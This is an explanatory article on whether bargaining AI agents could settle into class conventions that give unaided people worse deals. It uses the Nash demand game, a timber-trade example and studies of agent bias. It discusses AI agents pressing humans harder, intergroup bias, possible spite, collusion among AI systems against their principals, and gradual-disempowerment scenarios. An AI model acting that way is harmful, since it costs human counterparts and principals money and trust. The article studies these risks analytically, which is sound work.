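# Whether class conventions among AI agents threaten human interests

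## What a class convention among AI agents would be

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal someone has given it by taking actions such as negotiating or buying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the other party to a deal is its counterpart. The counterpart may be a human, a different AI model or a copy of the same model. Researchers who study how agents behave in groups have begun to ask whether agents would apply different rules to these different kinds of counterpart, and whether people would be worse off as a result.

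Suppose a furniture maker has an AI agent buy its timber. The maker would pay up to 1,000 dollars for one load, and the seller would accept anything above 900, so a deal creates a gain of 100 for them to divide. When the seller also uses an AI agent, the two agents settle on 950 and each side gains 50. When the seller is a sawmill owner who answers the messages herself, the purchasing agent opens lower, concedes less and closes at 930, so the maker gains 70 and the sawmill owner 30. The deals differ only in whether the seller's replies came from an AI agent or a person; the timber, the costs and the prices at which each side would walk away are the same.

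The agent may press people harder without having been told to. It may have a record of past deals in which people settled for less and other agents did not, so it expects a harder line with people to get better terms. The sawmill owner may have learned in turn that purchasing agents drop a seller who insists on 950. Their behaviour is then a convention, a pattern that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. A class convention prescribes different treatment for different kinds of counterpart. It depends on a tag, which is a visible mark of a counterpart's kind that has no bearing on what the parties are dividing. In the timber trade, the tag could be a "human" label in the ordering system or the ten minutes that the owner takes to reply.

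Conventions do not need an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Conventions are also arbitrary, because another pattern would have worked. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works as long as the group settles on one. A 70/30 split of the gains from timber is a less harmless example, because the sawmill owner cares a good deal which pattern is adopted.

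### The demand game

The standard model of such divisions is the Nash demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two parties each claim a share of a sum without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the sum, both get what they claimed; otherwise, neither gets anything. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) limits the claims to 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each cell of the table below shows the row party's payoff first and the column party's second.

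| | Column claims 30 | Column claims 50 | Column claims 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row claims 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Row claims 50** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **Row claims 70** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells in bold are Nash equilibria, pairs of claims at which neither party can do better by changing only its own claim. At 50/50, a party that raises its claim to 70 breaks the deal and gets 0, and a party that lowers its claim to 30 gets 30. At 70/30, the party with the large share would get less by claiming less. If the party with the small share claimed 50, the two claims would add up to 120 and it would get nothing. The same holds with the roles reversed. No other cell is an equilibrium. If both claim 30, for instance, either could get 70 by claiming 70 instead.

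The restriction to three claims is only for convenience. O'Connor (2022) points out in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that when parties can name any number, there are infinitely many equilibria, including 60/40 and 90/10. Like the three in the table, they all divide the whole sum. An unequal split therefore wastes nothing, and a marketplace operator who counted only completed deals and total gains could not tell a 70/30 market from a 50/50 one.

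The equilibrium a party ends up in depends on what it expects its opponents to claim. In Axtell and colleagues' simulation, each agent remembers the claims of its most recent opponents, treats their frequencies as probabilities and makes the claim with the highest expected payoff, though it occasionally claims at random. Two thresholds follow from the payoff table, and much of the later argument depends on them.

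Suppose first that counterparts claim either 70 or 50, and let *p* be the share who claim 70. A claim of 30 fits with both and always brings 30. A claim of 50 succeeds only against those who claim 50, so it brings 50 × (1 − *p*) on average. Giving way is the better choice when

30 > 50 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.4.

So claiming 30 is better than claiming 50 once more than 40% of counterparts claim 70, even if they are not a majority. If half of them claim 70, for example, holding out for an equal split brings an average of 25, compared with 30 for submitting.

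Now suppose that counterparts claim either 30 or 50, and let *q* be the share who claim 30. A claim of 50 always succeeds. A claim of 70 succeeds only against those who give way and brings 70 × *q* on average. Pressing is the better choice when

70 × *q* > 50, that is, when *q* > 5/7, or about 71%.

If only 60% of counterparts claim 30, an agent that claims 70 averages 42, which is less than the 50 it would get from an even split. Claiming 70 is better than claiming 50 only if more than 5/7 of counterparts claim 30.

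The exact figures depend on the claims chosen. With a milder split of 60/40, giving way is worthwhile once more than 20% of counterparts press, but pressing is worthwhile only while more than 5/6 give way. This is because agents lose less by giving way, and gain less by pressing, when the inequality is small.

### What a tag adds

In a population whose agents all look alike, a 70/30 split cannot be the general rule. One agent has to claim 70 and the other 30, and two strangers have no way to tell who should claim which. If both claim 70, both get nothing. An even split avoids this problem because both agents make the same claim.

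Without tags, agents can fall into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which some claim 70, others claim 30, and nobody claims 50. An agent that has only met claims of 30 and 70 has no reason to try 50, because 50 succeeds against the same opponents as 70 and brings less. Often two high claims meet and both fail, or two low claims leave 40 unclaimed. In one such run, the average share was about a quarter of the sum, half of what an even split would have given. But the agents kept moving between high and low claims, so no lasting upper or lower class formed.

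Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent one of two tags, dark or light. The tag made no difference to competence, since all agents remembered the same number of encounters and followed the same rule. It only let an agent keep separate records of dark and light opponents and choose its claim accordingly. In one run, with 50 agents of each type and a memory of 20 encounters, agents with the same tag split evenly after 225 periods, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent claimed 70 and the light agent 30.

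The thresholds explain how such a state persists. If a light agent's other dark opponents all claimed 50, it starts claiming 30 once 9 of the last 20 claimed 70. A dark agent whose other light opponents all claimed 50 starts claiming 70 once 15 of the last 20 claimed 30. An accidental run of high claims from dark agents can push some light agents over their threshold. Their low claims then enter the dark agents' memories, and past a certain point every encounter confirms what both groups already expect. Different accidents could have given the light agents the advantage or led the two groups to an even split. All three outcomes are equilibria between the groups, and as O'Connor notes, members of the disadvantaged group can't do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. How far the result holds outside this model is disputed. Even within the model, the even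 split is the most stable outcome in the very long run, and *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch 2018) interprets a reworked version as showing how existing biases harden rather than how classes emerge.

The timber trade has the same structure, with AI agents in place of the dark group and unaided people (those who deal directly, without an agent acting for them) in place of the light group. It is an unequal convention, a class convention in which one kind regularly claims the large share and the other the small one.

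How much people lose under the convention depends on how often they deal with agents. In a market with random pairing and equal numbers of people and agents, people would average 40 per deal and agents 60. With nine agents to every person, people would average 32, because nearly all their deals would be with agents, and agents would average only 52, because they would rarely meet a person. As agents become more common, each person loses more, while each agent's gain shrinks toward zero.

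Some philosophers might not call this a convention. David Lewis's 1969 definition, as Smit sets it out, requires everyone to have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and the two parties to a 70/30 split do not. Both prefer a deal to no deal, but they disagree about which deal. The split does meet the condition that matters most here, which is that once all but one conform, everybody would rather the last one conformed too. If the sawmill owner holds out alone, she loses her 30 and the furniture maker loses its 70.

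### Convention, bias and skill

A record of lopsided deals does not prove that a convention caused them. The purchasing agent might be biased against people, or it might bargain better than they do.

A bias here means a leaning that does not depend on what others do. An agent biased against people would claim 70 from them because they are people, and would keep doing so even after people stopped giving way and deals began to fail. The best-known kind is intergroup bias, which means favouring one's own group over another even when the groups are arbitrary. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports intergroup bias among language-model agents, though in its test the bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human.

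An advantage in skill is different again because it needs no shared history. An agent that can read a thousand past contracts, never gets tired and correctly guesses a human seller's lowest price will get good terms at their first meeting. In the demand game, each party just names a number, so there is no room for such skill, and the game can show that unequal shares do not require unequal ability. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which two algorithms that learn to bargain from the results of repeated play reach an unequal equilibrium, with no inequality in the training data for them to copy.

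Real cases will be less clear-cut than these definitions, because being human is not a pure tag. People are slower than software and have other uses for their time. If the sawmill owner gives way because she has other customers waiting, part of her loss comes from a real difference in bargaining position. A convention would explain only the rest of her loss, and one sign of it would be that the agent pressed just as hard against a person with a whole afternoon to spare.

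One way to tell a convention from a bias is to keep the tags the same and change what the agent has seen. If the purchasing agent receives a record in which people always held out for 950, an agent following a convention should move to an even split, while a biased agent should not change. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran this kind of experiment on language models that divided points between members of two groups, and favouritism mostly changed with the record. Deals alone are poor evidence. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that populations in quite different states can behave alike yet differ in stability, so a study of norms must also examine the agents' expectations.

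These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A bias is a property of the individual agent, so its developer can retrain it, and an agent that loses the bias treats people better whatever the rest of the market does. If the problem is skill, retraining the agent to be fair-minded may not help, and the sawmill owner needs better advice or a capable agent of her own. Hiding whether a counterpart is a person or an AI would defeat both a bias and a convention, since both rely on that tag, but it would do little against a more skilled bargainer.

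A convention is harder to fix one party at a time. Suppose the furniture maker instructs its agent to claim only 50 from people, but people have learned to expect agents to claim 70 and still claim only 30. Under the payoff table, the maker now gets 50 instead of 70, the sawmill owner still gets 30, and nobody gets the remaining 20. In real haggling, the agent could offer the sawmill owner 950, which would give her the 20, but the maker would still be paying for a reform that its rivals had not adopted. If she instead insists on 50 while the agent still claims 70, she gets nothing.

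To change the convention, enough people have to hold out together. Agents do better with an even split once more than 2/7 of people, about 29%, refuse to go below 50. Until then, each of those people forgoes 30 on every deal with an agent that still claims 70. Conversely, people do better to hold out for 50 once more than 60% of agents have stopped claiming 70. A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention. In a simulation in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), 24 language-model agents had all settled on one name for a thing, and six agents committed to another name overturned the convention within 162 interactions. With two of the models in that study, no share of committed agents that the researchers tried was enough. Names are also easier to change than an unequal split, because nobody loses when a name changes,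 while the side with the larger share loses when the split becomes even.

A pattern may also persist for a different reason than the one that started it. Suppose an early generation of purchasing agents had a slight bias against people, or dealt with people who gave way because they were busy. In either case, the record would fill with deals in which people claimed little. Later agents with no bias, dealing with people who had plenty of time, would still do better by pressing for more, and people would still gain nothing by resisting. A developer could then remove the original bias completely without changing the prices.

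### The claim in dispute

The claim is that large numbers of AI agents that bargain and trade could settle into class conventions that leave people worse off than if the agents treated every counterpart by the same rule. The sawmill owner who gets 30 is still better off than if she had sold no timber, so the complaint is that she gets 20 less than she would under an even split.

Those who take the concern seriously think such conventions could form without anyone intending them and could be hard for people to undo. Some critics reply that the real conflict is among the people the agents act for, since the 20 that the sawmill owner loses goes to the furniture maker and the agent is only the instrument. Other critics doubt that the conventions would form or last, because they think the unequal outcomes are an artifact of models with three possible claims, fixed tags and no chance to take one's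 timber elsewhere.

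## The case that such conventions could leave people worse off

The case for concern rests on five premises.

1. AI agents can tell human counterparts from machines, at least well enough to act on the difference.
2. They treat the two differently, for instance by claiming more from people.
3. The pattern becomes mutually expected. Agents expect people to settle for less, and people expect agents to press.
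4. People adapt by asking for less.
5. The losses add up over many deals and fall on the same people.

If all five hold, unaided people end up worse off than they would be if agents treated every counterpart by the same rule.

### Where the argument could fail

An agent can satisfy the first premise without knowing that the sawmill owner is human. It only has to respond to something that tends to go with being human, such as slow replies or a style of writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models tended to choose goods advertised in machine-written text, even though the prompt didn't identify the author.

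The rarer people are, the more reliable the mark has to be. Suppose people claim 30 from agents, while agents claim 50 from one another. An agent that claims 70 gets it from a person but loses the deal with another agent, so claiming 70 beats claiming 50 only if more than 5/7 of the counterparts it takes for human are human. When half of all counterparts are people, a test that is right 90% of the time easily meets this standard. When only one in ten is a person, half of those the same test identifies as human are agents. Claiming 70 from that group earns an average of 35, when claiming 50 would have earned 50. The first premise is therefore false in a market where people are rare and the marks are unreliable, or where people can easily pass for agents.

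The second premise is false if developers train agents to make everyone the same offer and the agents still do so in real trade. It is also false where sellers post fixed prices. But such training may be fragile. In Wang and colleagues' study, describing counterparts as "human" suppressed the agents' bias, but the bias returned once the agents became unsure whether their counterparts were human. Agents that doubt a seller is human might then give that seller neither the protection they extend to people nor the terms they give each other.

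Agents can come to expect the same pattern from each other only if they remember past deals or have some other common source of expectations. The third premise would be false if every agent started each deal afresh, or if different firms' agents behaved so differently that people could not form any expectation about them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think many agents will probably run on a few similar models and so share biases, which would make a common pattern easier to reach. If a single model ran 45% of all purchasing agents, one update to it could push the market overnight past the 40% threshold at which people do better by giving way.

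The fourth premise depends on how badly people need the sale. A sawmill owner with one possible buyer will probably give way soon, while one with ten may never have to. People could also refuse bad splits on principle or get agents of their own. The premise also assumes that people know when they are dealing with an agent. If the sawmill owner can't tell, she has to ask every buyer for the same share, and once more than 40% of her buyers press for the large share, she does better to ask for the small one, even from buyers who would have split evenly. She then asks for less in her deals with other people too.

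As for the last premise, an owner who sells 100 loads a year at a loss of 20 dollars each loses 2,000 dollars a year. She might get some of it back as a customer, if firms whose agents buy cheaply also sell cheaply. Hammond and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which several AI systems each treat the same people slightly worse and the effects add up. They note that systems designed to decide together could instead cancel out each other's unfairness.

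Economic growth would complicate the premise but not refute it. If agents found better matches between mills and workshops, so that each load produced a gain of 170 dollars instead of 100, the owner's 30% would come to 51 dollars, slightly more than half of the old gain. She would be better off than before the agents arrived, but still 34 dollars short of an even split. Whether that should trouble anyone depends on which comparison matters more, and the claim as stated is about the comparison with an even split.

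### Why it needs no hostility and no plan

Everyone in the timber trade could be behaving reasonably, and none of them has to know that there is a pattern. The agent and the sawmill owner each do what pays best given what they expect of the other. The furniture maker never asked the agent to treat people worse, but sees that timber costs have fallen and leaves the agent alone.

Hostility could still appear for other reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggest that competitive training might select for spite towards out-groups, especially when it rewards agents for doing better than others rather than for doing well. A spiteful agent would hurt people even when doing so left it worse off, unlike the agents in the five premises, which press only while they benefit.

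The pattern would also be hard to see from a single sale, because timber prices vary for many reasons. Suppose loads sold through agents fetch 950 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 and a normal distribution. About one in eleven of those loads would sell for 930 or less anyway, so a single sale at 930 would give the sawmill owner very little evidence of a gap. An average of 930 over 100 loads would be strong evidence, since chance typically moves an average of that many loads by only about 1.50. But to notice the gap, she would need to know what buyers paid sellers who had agents, and she normally sees only her own prices.

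Even someone with full records of agents' actions could miss bias between groups. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents into two groups with made-up names and had them interact for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent chose how to act towards a randomly assigned partner, with options such as cooperating, complimenting, criticising and gossiping. When the group names were hidden, agents showed no favouritism. When the names were visible, agents built on all six models that Lee tested treated their own group better, yet the share of negative actions did not rise. The bias lay entirely in who received which action, so an auditor who only counted criticisms and compliments would have missed it.

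The gap in trust between the groups was still growing when the simulation ended, and had reached 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. This gives some support to the idea that small differences accumulate, but Lee built part of the growth into the rules. A friendly act raised trust on both sides, and the agents saw their own trust scores before choosing the next action. All members of both groups were AI agents running on fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that agents would treat people this way.

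### Two scenarios

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways a preference for machine-written text could harm people on a large scale. They study which offer a model picks rather than how two parties divide a gain, but their scenarios show how the concern might look outside the demand game.

In the more conservative scenario, AI remains mostly an assistant. Companies and institutions receive more job applications, product offers and proposals than they can read, so they use language models to sift them. The models favour submissions that another good model helped to write, so people who write without such help lose out on sales and jobs. Others pay for a subscription to avoid this. Laurito and colleagues call this payment a "gate tax" and regard it as a harm in itself, because people pay it to protect themselves from a defect in someone else's software.

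The size of the tax depends on what a good model costs and who can get one. It may also fall unevenly. Laurito and colleagues could not tell whether the models were reacting to human prose in general or to signs of particular groups, such as a writer's class or nationality. If they were reacting to signs of particular groups, the bias would be strongest against some of the people least able to afford a good model.

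Laurito and colleagues call their other scenario speculative. In it, AI agents trade as independent actors alongside firms built around their own closed models. Only these agents and firms can use the best models, so ordinary people can't pay the gate tax even if they have the money. The agents and firms gradually trade more with each other and less with everyone else, and people who work without such models end up in a separate and poorer part of the economy. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that this segregation could also happen without any bias.

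Laurito and colleagues draw on research into cumulative disadvantage, which studies how discrimination in one area of life makes people worse off in others, to explain why the damage might grow. They quote the economists Lang and Spitzer (2020), who wrote that "discrimination works as a system". They name three channels, and the sawmill owner could suffer from each. Lost sales leave her with less capital, so she can't replace an old drying kiln. Agents that deal mainly with other agents form networks she can't enter, so she hears about new orders late. Her timber really is wetter than her competitors' because she couldn't replace the kiln. Once enough unaided sellers are in her position, a buyer who knows only that a person is selling a load has good reason to expect worse timber.

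The last channel is the most important for class conventions. Laurito and colleagues define discrimination narrowly, as a consequential pattern of choices that tracks a candidate's identity but nothing else relevant to the choice. An agent that presses people because they do give way would not be discriminating in this sense, since its prediction is correct. But an earlier bias may have made that prediction correct. Competition might gradually remove such a bias before it has this effect, though economists disagree about this, as Laurito and colleagues note.

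### How the claim relates to wider arguments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden AI takeover. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need human work and thought. A consumer can buy a cup of coffee, for example, because someone needs her labour and pays her for it. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also be more effective than people at pursuing the rewards these systems already offer for outcomes that are bad for people. Since money buys political influence and politics shapes the economy, losses in one area lead to losses in another, until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens.

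This argument shares a good deal with the five premises. Kulveit and colleagues assume no "coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, only people and institutions following their own incentives, and they expect businesses to leave hiring and the choice of suppliers increasingly to AI. But the cause they describe, the replacement of human labour, would operate even if agents offered people the same terms as everyone else. They come closest to the present claim when they quote a scenario from a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, but the companies in it are "preferentially engaging with other fully automated companies" to close deals faster.

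*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A class convention would need only agents that can haggle and remember past prices, so the concern about such conventions could survive even if gradual disempowerment turned out to be wrong.

Hammond and colleagues focus on the structure of networks. They write that AI systems may choose to interact with other AI systems more than with people, because machines are more available, faster, cheaper or more compatible, or because of bias. This could give AI systems a more central role than anyone intended and distribute resources or power unequally. Their harmless example is an online forum where bots meant to enliven the discussion talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

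The report also warns of "agentic inequality", in which people with powerful agents out-negotiate people with weak agents or none. That advantage would come from skill or access rather than from a class convention. So the report describes conditions in which a class convention could do damage, but it gives no evidence that agents would settle on a 70/30 split with people.

This claim is much weaker than the claim that AI systems would knowingly side with each other against humans. If nearly everyone in the timber trade began refusing to take less than half, agents that follow a convention would go back to even splits. Agents in an alliance might keep pressing for more than half, or buy from another agent at a higher price than a person was asking, and let their principals bear the cost. Hammond and colleagues treat such unwanted cooperation between AI systems separately, as collusion. To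 show an alliance, a researcher would need evidence that agents sacrificed their principals' interests to help one another, not just that people got poor prices.

### From worse prices to exclusion

The possible harms differ a great deal in size, and the larger ones are not simply more of the same.

| Harm | In the timber trade | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse prices | The owner sells at 930 instead of 950 | Premises 1 to 4 for a lasting gap, and premise 5 for a serious loss |
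| Refusal to deal | The agent ignores her offer and buys from a seller with an agent | Premises 1 and 2, and enough other sellers; people need not give way |
| Exclusion from the market | Hardly any buyer looks at offers from unaided people | Premises 1, 2 and 5 across most buyers at once, and no affordable agent for her to use; premise 3 would make it last |

Worse prices for people partly reduce the risk that agents will refuse to deal with them. If an agent gets 70 dollars a load from people and only 50 from other agents, it should seek people out unless dealing with them has some drawback, such as a day's wait for an answer. If people also split evenly, the smallest drawback makes another agent the better partner, but under a 70/30 split the furniture maker still does better with a human seller as long as the delay costs less than 20 dollars a load. Some people might therefore accept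 the small share to stay in the market, and part of what they lost would then compensate for a real inconvenience. A bias towards machine-written offers leads to refusal more directly, because the agent may reject the sawmill owner's advertisement before any haggling starts.

Exclusion can sustain itself much as a bad price can. If buyers' agents stop looking at offers from unaided people, those people stop making offers, and the next generation of agents finds no record of anyone buying from them.

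Kulveit and colleagues worry most about two further outcomes, which they call relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A bargaining convention alone would not cause either. The sawmill owner still gains 30 dollars from every load she sells under it, and people whom agents shut out could still trade with one another as long as they had work to sell and could afford the land and energy to live on.

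## The objection that the real conflict is among the people the agents act for

The 20 dollars that the sawmill owner loses on each load go to the furniture maker, whose purchasing agent has no bank account and no use for cheap timber. On this view, an agent's gain is its owner's gain, so the conflict is between people with good agents and people without them, and calling it "AI against human" is misleading.

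Comparing AI agents with human intermediaries makes the objection hard to dismiss. A homeowner who sells through a skilled estate agent may get more than a neighbour who sells alone, but people don't consider this a conflict between estate agents and humanity. A human buyer employed by the maker could do anything the purchasing agent does to the sawmill owner. He could keep a record of past deals, notice that small mills settle for less and press them harder. The split would still be 70/30, and people would still receive all 100 between them.

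*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the objection some theoretical support. A human employee has their own values and may want things that the employer does not. According to LaCroix, an AI agent has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed. If that is right, an agent that makes a deal for someone has no separate claim on that person's share. LaCroix adds, however, that people can never specify an objective completely and correctly, so an agent may still work against the person it acts for.

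If the objection is correct, rules meant to protect humans from AI could also hurt people. A rule that forced agents to split evenly with unaided sellers would take 20 dollars a load from the furniture maker. The maker might run a struggling workshop, and the seller might be a rich landowner who chooses not to use an agent.

### How the law assigns an agent's acts

Lawmakers have largely taken the critics' view of what an agent is. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can write into their own law. The UN Information Service (2024) says it covers contracts made with AI and deals between machines. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on it that December without a vote.

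Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. Article 10 adds that, unless other law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. In the timber trade, then, the agent's offer of 930 is the furniture maker's offer, even if nobody at the firm saw it.

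UNCITRAL's guide to the law calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". To identify the responsible person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. The guide starts from the principle that a business using such a system bears the risk of its output. An optional Article 8 limits this principle when the result is highly unexpected. Suppose the agent agreed to pay 9,500 dollars for a load worth about 950. If the sawmill owner could tell that the maker had not expected this and could not reasonably have done so, she could not hold the maker to the price. The article would not help her if the price were 930 dollars, because that would only be a hard bargain.

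In California lawsuits over harm, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section comes from Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained the problem behind the bill. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen a harm and deserves blame for it, and both questions become difficult when a system behaves in ways its developer did not foresee.

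The California rule doesn't settle whether a developer or a user should pay, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. It also creates no new right to sue. The sawmill owner would first need to have suffered a harm that the law recognises, and a low price that she accepted usually isn't one.

These laws support the objection as an account of responsibility. They don't show who ends up with the money, because a principal can be responsible for an agent that serves it badly. UNCITRAL also acknowledges in its guide that many businesses now use systems run by other companies and have only limited control over them. The Model Law leaves dealings between such a business and its provider to other law.

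### Choosing a tough agent on purpose

The objection is strongest when the principal wants the harsh rule. A bargainer can sometimes do better by handing the negotiation to someone who cannot give way, a tactic economists call strategic delegation.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the logic with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the house for $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. Now suppose he is an agent for a company whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, she can choose only between $16,000 and no sale. The company gets the lower price because its agent cannot offer more.

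Schelling described two ways an agent can make a threat or a limit believable. The agent may have instructions that the other side can see are hard to change. Or it may have incentives of its own. A car insurer's threat to go to court, for example, can be more convincing than a driver's, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later claims.

The furniture maker could use the first method by publishing a fixed ceiling of 930 dollars a load for purchases from unaided sellers. In the demand game this is a visible commitment to claim 70, and the sawmill owner's best reply is to claim 30. The ceiling would work at their first meeting, without any record of past deals or general expectation about how agents behave.

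The maker also has a reason to apply the ceiling only to people. A seller's agent might also have a fixed limit, and if both sides were committed to 70, the deal would fail. Schelling considered a population in which only the members of one cult can make binding promises. Members have an advantage over everyone else because an outsider's "final" offer isn't binding. If software can bind itself and people can't, software has the same advantage over people.

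Suppose half of the maker's counterparts are people who give way to a visible commitment, and half are agents that insist on 50. The maker can compare three rules:

- Claiming 70 from everyone brings an average of 35, because every deal with an agent fails.
- Claiming 50 from everyone brings 50.
- Claiming 70 from people and 50 from agents brings 60.

The last rule treats counterparts differently depending on whether they are machines or people. A principal could choose it for profit alone, without liking machines or disliking people.

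Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when the players in a game act through agents and everyone knows the terms of the agents' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome (one in which nobody could get more without someone else getting less) can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each party's plan remains its best choice at every stage, so no plan rests on an empty threat.

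Every division of the timber gain that uses up the whole 100 is Pareto optimal. Insofar as the theorem applies to the timber trade, delegation could therefore lock in either a 70/30 split or an even one. The theorem fits a sawmill owner who has her own agent better than one who answers messages herself.

An AI agent is not automatically good at this kind of commitment, because the maker can usually rewrite its instructions in a minute and the sawmill owner normally can't read them. Schelling warned that a commitment the other side can't see gives up flexibility for nothing. People also don't always use delegates to be tough. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, but it also cites work in which delegation led to selfishness or cheating.

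The maker could publicly drop the ceiling to find out whether its policy or a wider convention keeps the price down. If the sawmill owner then asks for 950, the policy was responsible. If she still asks for only 930 because that is what she expects any agent to pay, a convention has formed, perhaps because many firms once had the same policy.

### Better models and better instructions

Some of the best evidence that better agents enrich their owners comes from *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. Anthropic recruited 69 employees for a week-long market in used belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each then got a $100 budget and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's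 messaging platform, and their owners could not step in.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the markets differed. They exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

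The random assignment separates the effect of the model from the effect of the person. The same participant completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer, which is about 13% and 12% of the average price of 20.05 dollars. In one case, the same buyer got a broken folding bike for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

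These figures may overstate the difference in haggling, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals. As Anthropic points out, Opus may have been better at both finding promising trades and negotiating them. The participants were also volunteers from a single company, trading under little competitive pressure.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had obtained for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a difference that could easily be chance.

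Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also set asking prices about 26 dollars higher, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. A sample this small could have missed a moderate effect. The lack of a significant effect is also consistent with Schelling's argument, since an instruction to "negotiate hard" is not a fixed limit that the other side can see.

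Project Deal shows a skill gap, not a class convention. Every counterpart was an AI agent, so the experiment could not show how agents treat unaided people. Anthropic also did not vary what an agent knew about the model on the other side, so the experiment could not show whether Opus claimed more because it was facing Haiku. A more skilled negotiator gets better terms from almost any counterpart. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) likewise reports large differences in negotiating skill between AI agents.

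The instructions mattered much more in an experiment that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) report in *Agentic Interactions*. Participants wrote prompts for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for 18,000 dollars and the buyer could buy from a dealer for 22,000, so the agents had 4,000 dollars to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Every participant wrote prompts for both roles, could test them as often as they liked and earned a bonus that depended on how much their agents gained. Other participants haggled over the same car themselves.

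People's results varied at least as much with agents as without them. Characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and finds that some kinds of people have more of it than others. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference.

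Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with this one. The reason may be that the experiments tested different kinds of instruction. A passing request for toughness in a ten-minute interview gives an agent much less guidance than a strategy someone wrote and tested for money. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Both results favour the objection, because the gains went to people who had a stronger model or wrote better prompts. The work of Imas and colleagues also poses a problem for the idea of a class convention, because such a convention needs agents to be similar enough for people to know what to expect of them.

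But automation may bring more people like her into contact with skilled bargainers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms can use agents to haggle with suppliers that were once too small to be worth the trouble. A purchasing department that used to pay the sawmill's list price might now negotiate every load.

### How much of the gain reaches people

The objection assumes that everything an agent gains goes to a person. A short calculation, original to this reference, shows how much depends on that assumption. Let λ (lambda) be the leakage, the share of an agent's bargaining gain that reaches no human.

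Suppose an agent takes 70 and an unaided person takes 30. The agent's principal receives 70 × (1 − λ), so people together receive

30 + 70 × (1 − λ) = 100 − 70λ.

Under an equal split, they would receive

50 + 50 × (1 − λ) = 100 − 50λ.

The unaided person loses 20 compared with an equal split. The principal receives 20 × (1 − λ) of that, and nobody receives the difference, 20λ.

| Leakage (λ) | Principal's share at 70/30 | People's total at 70/30 | People's total at 50/50 | Cost of the convention to people as a whole |
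|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 93 | 95 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
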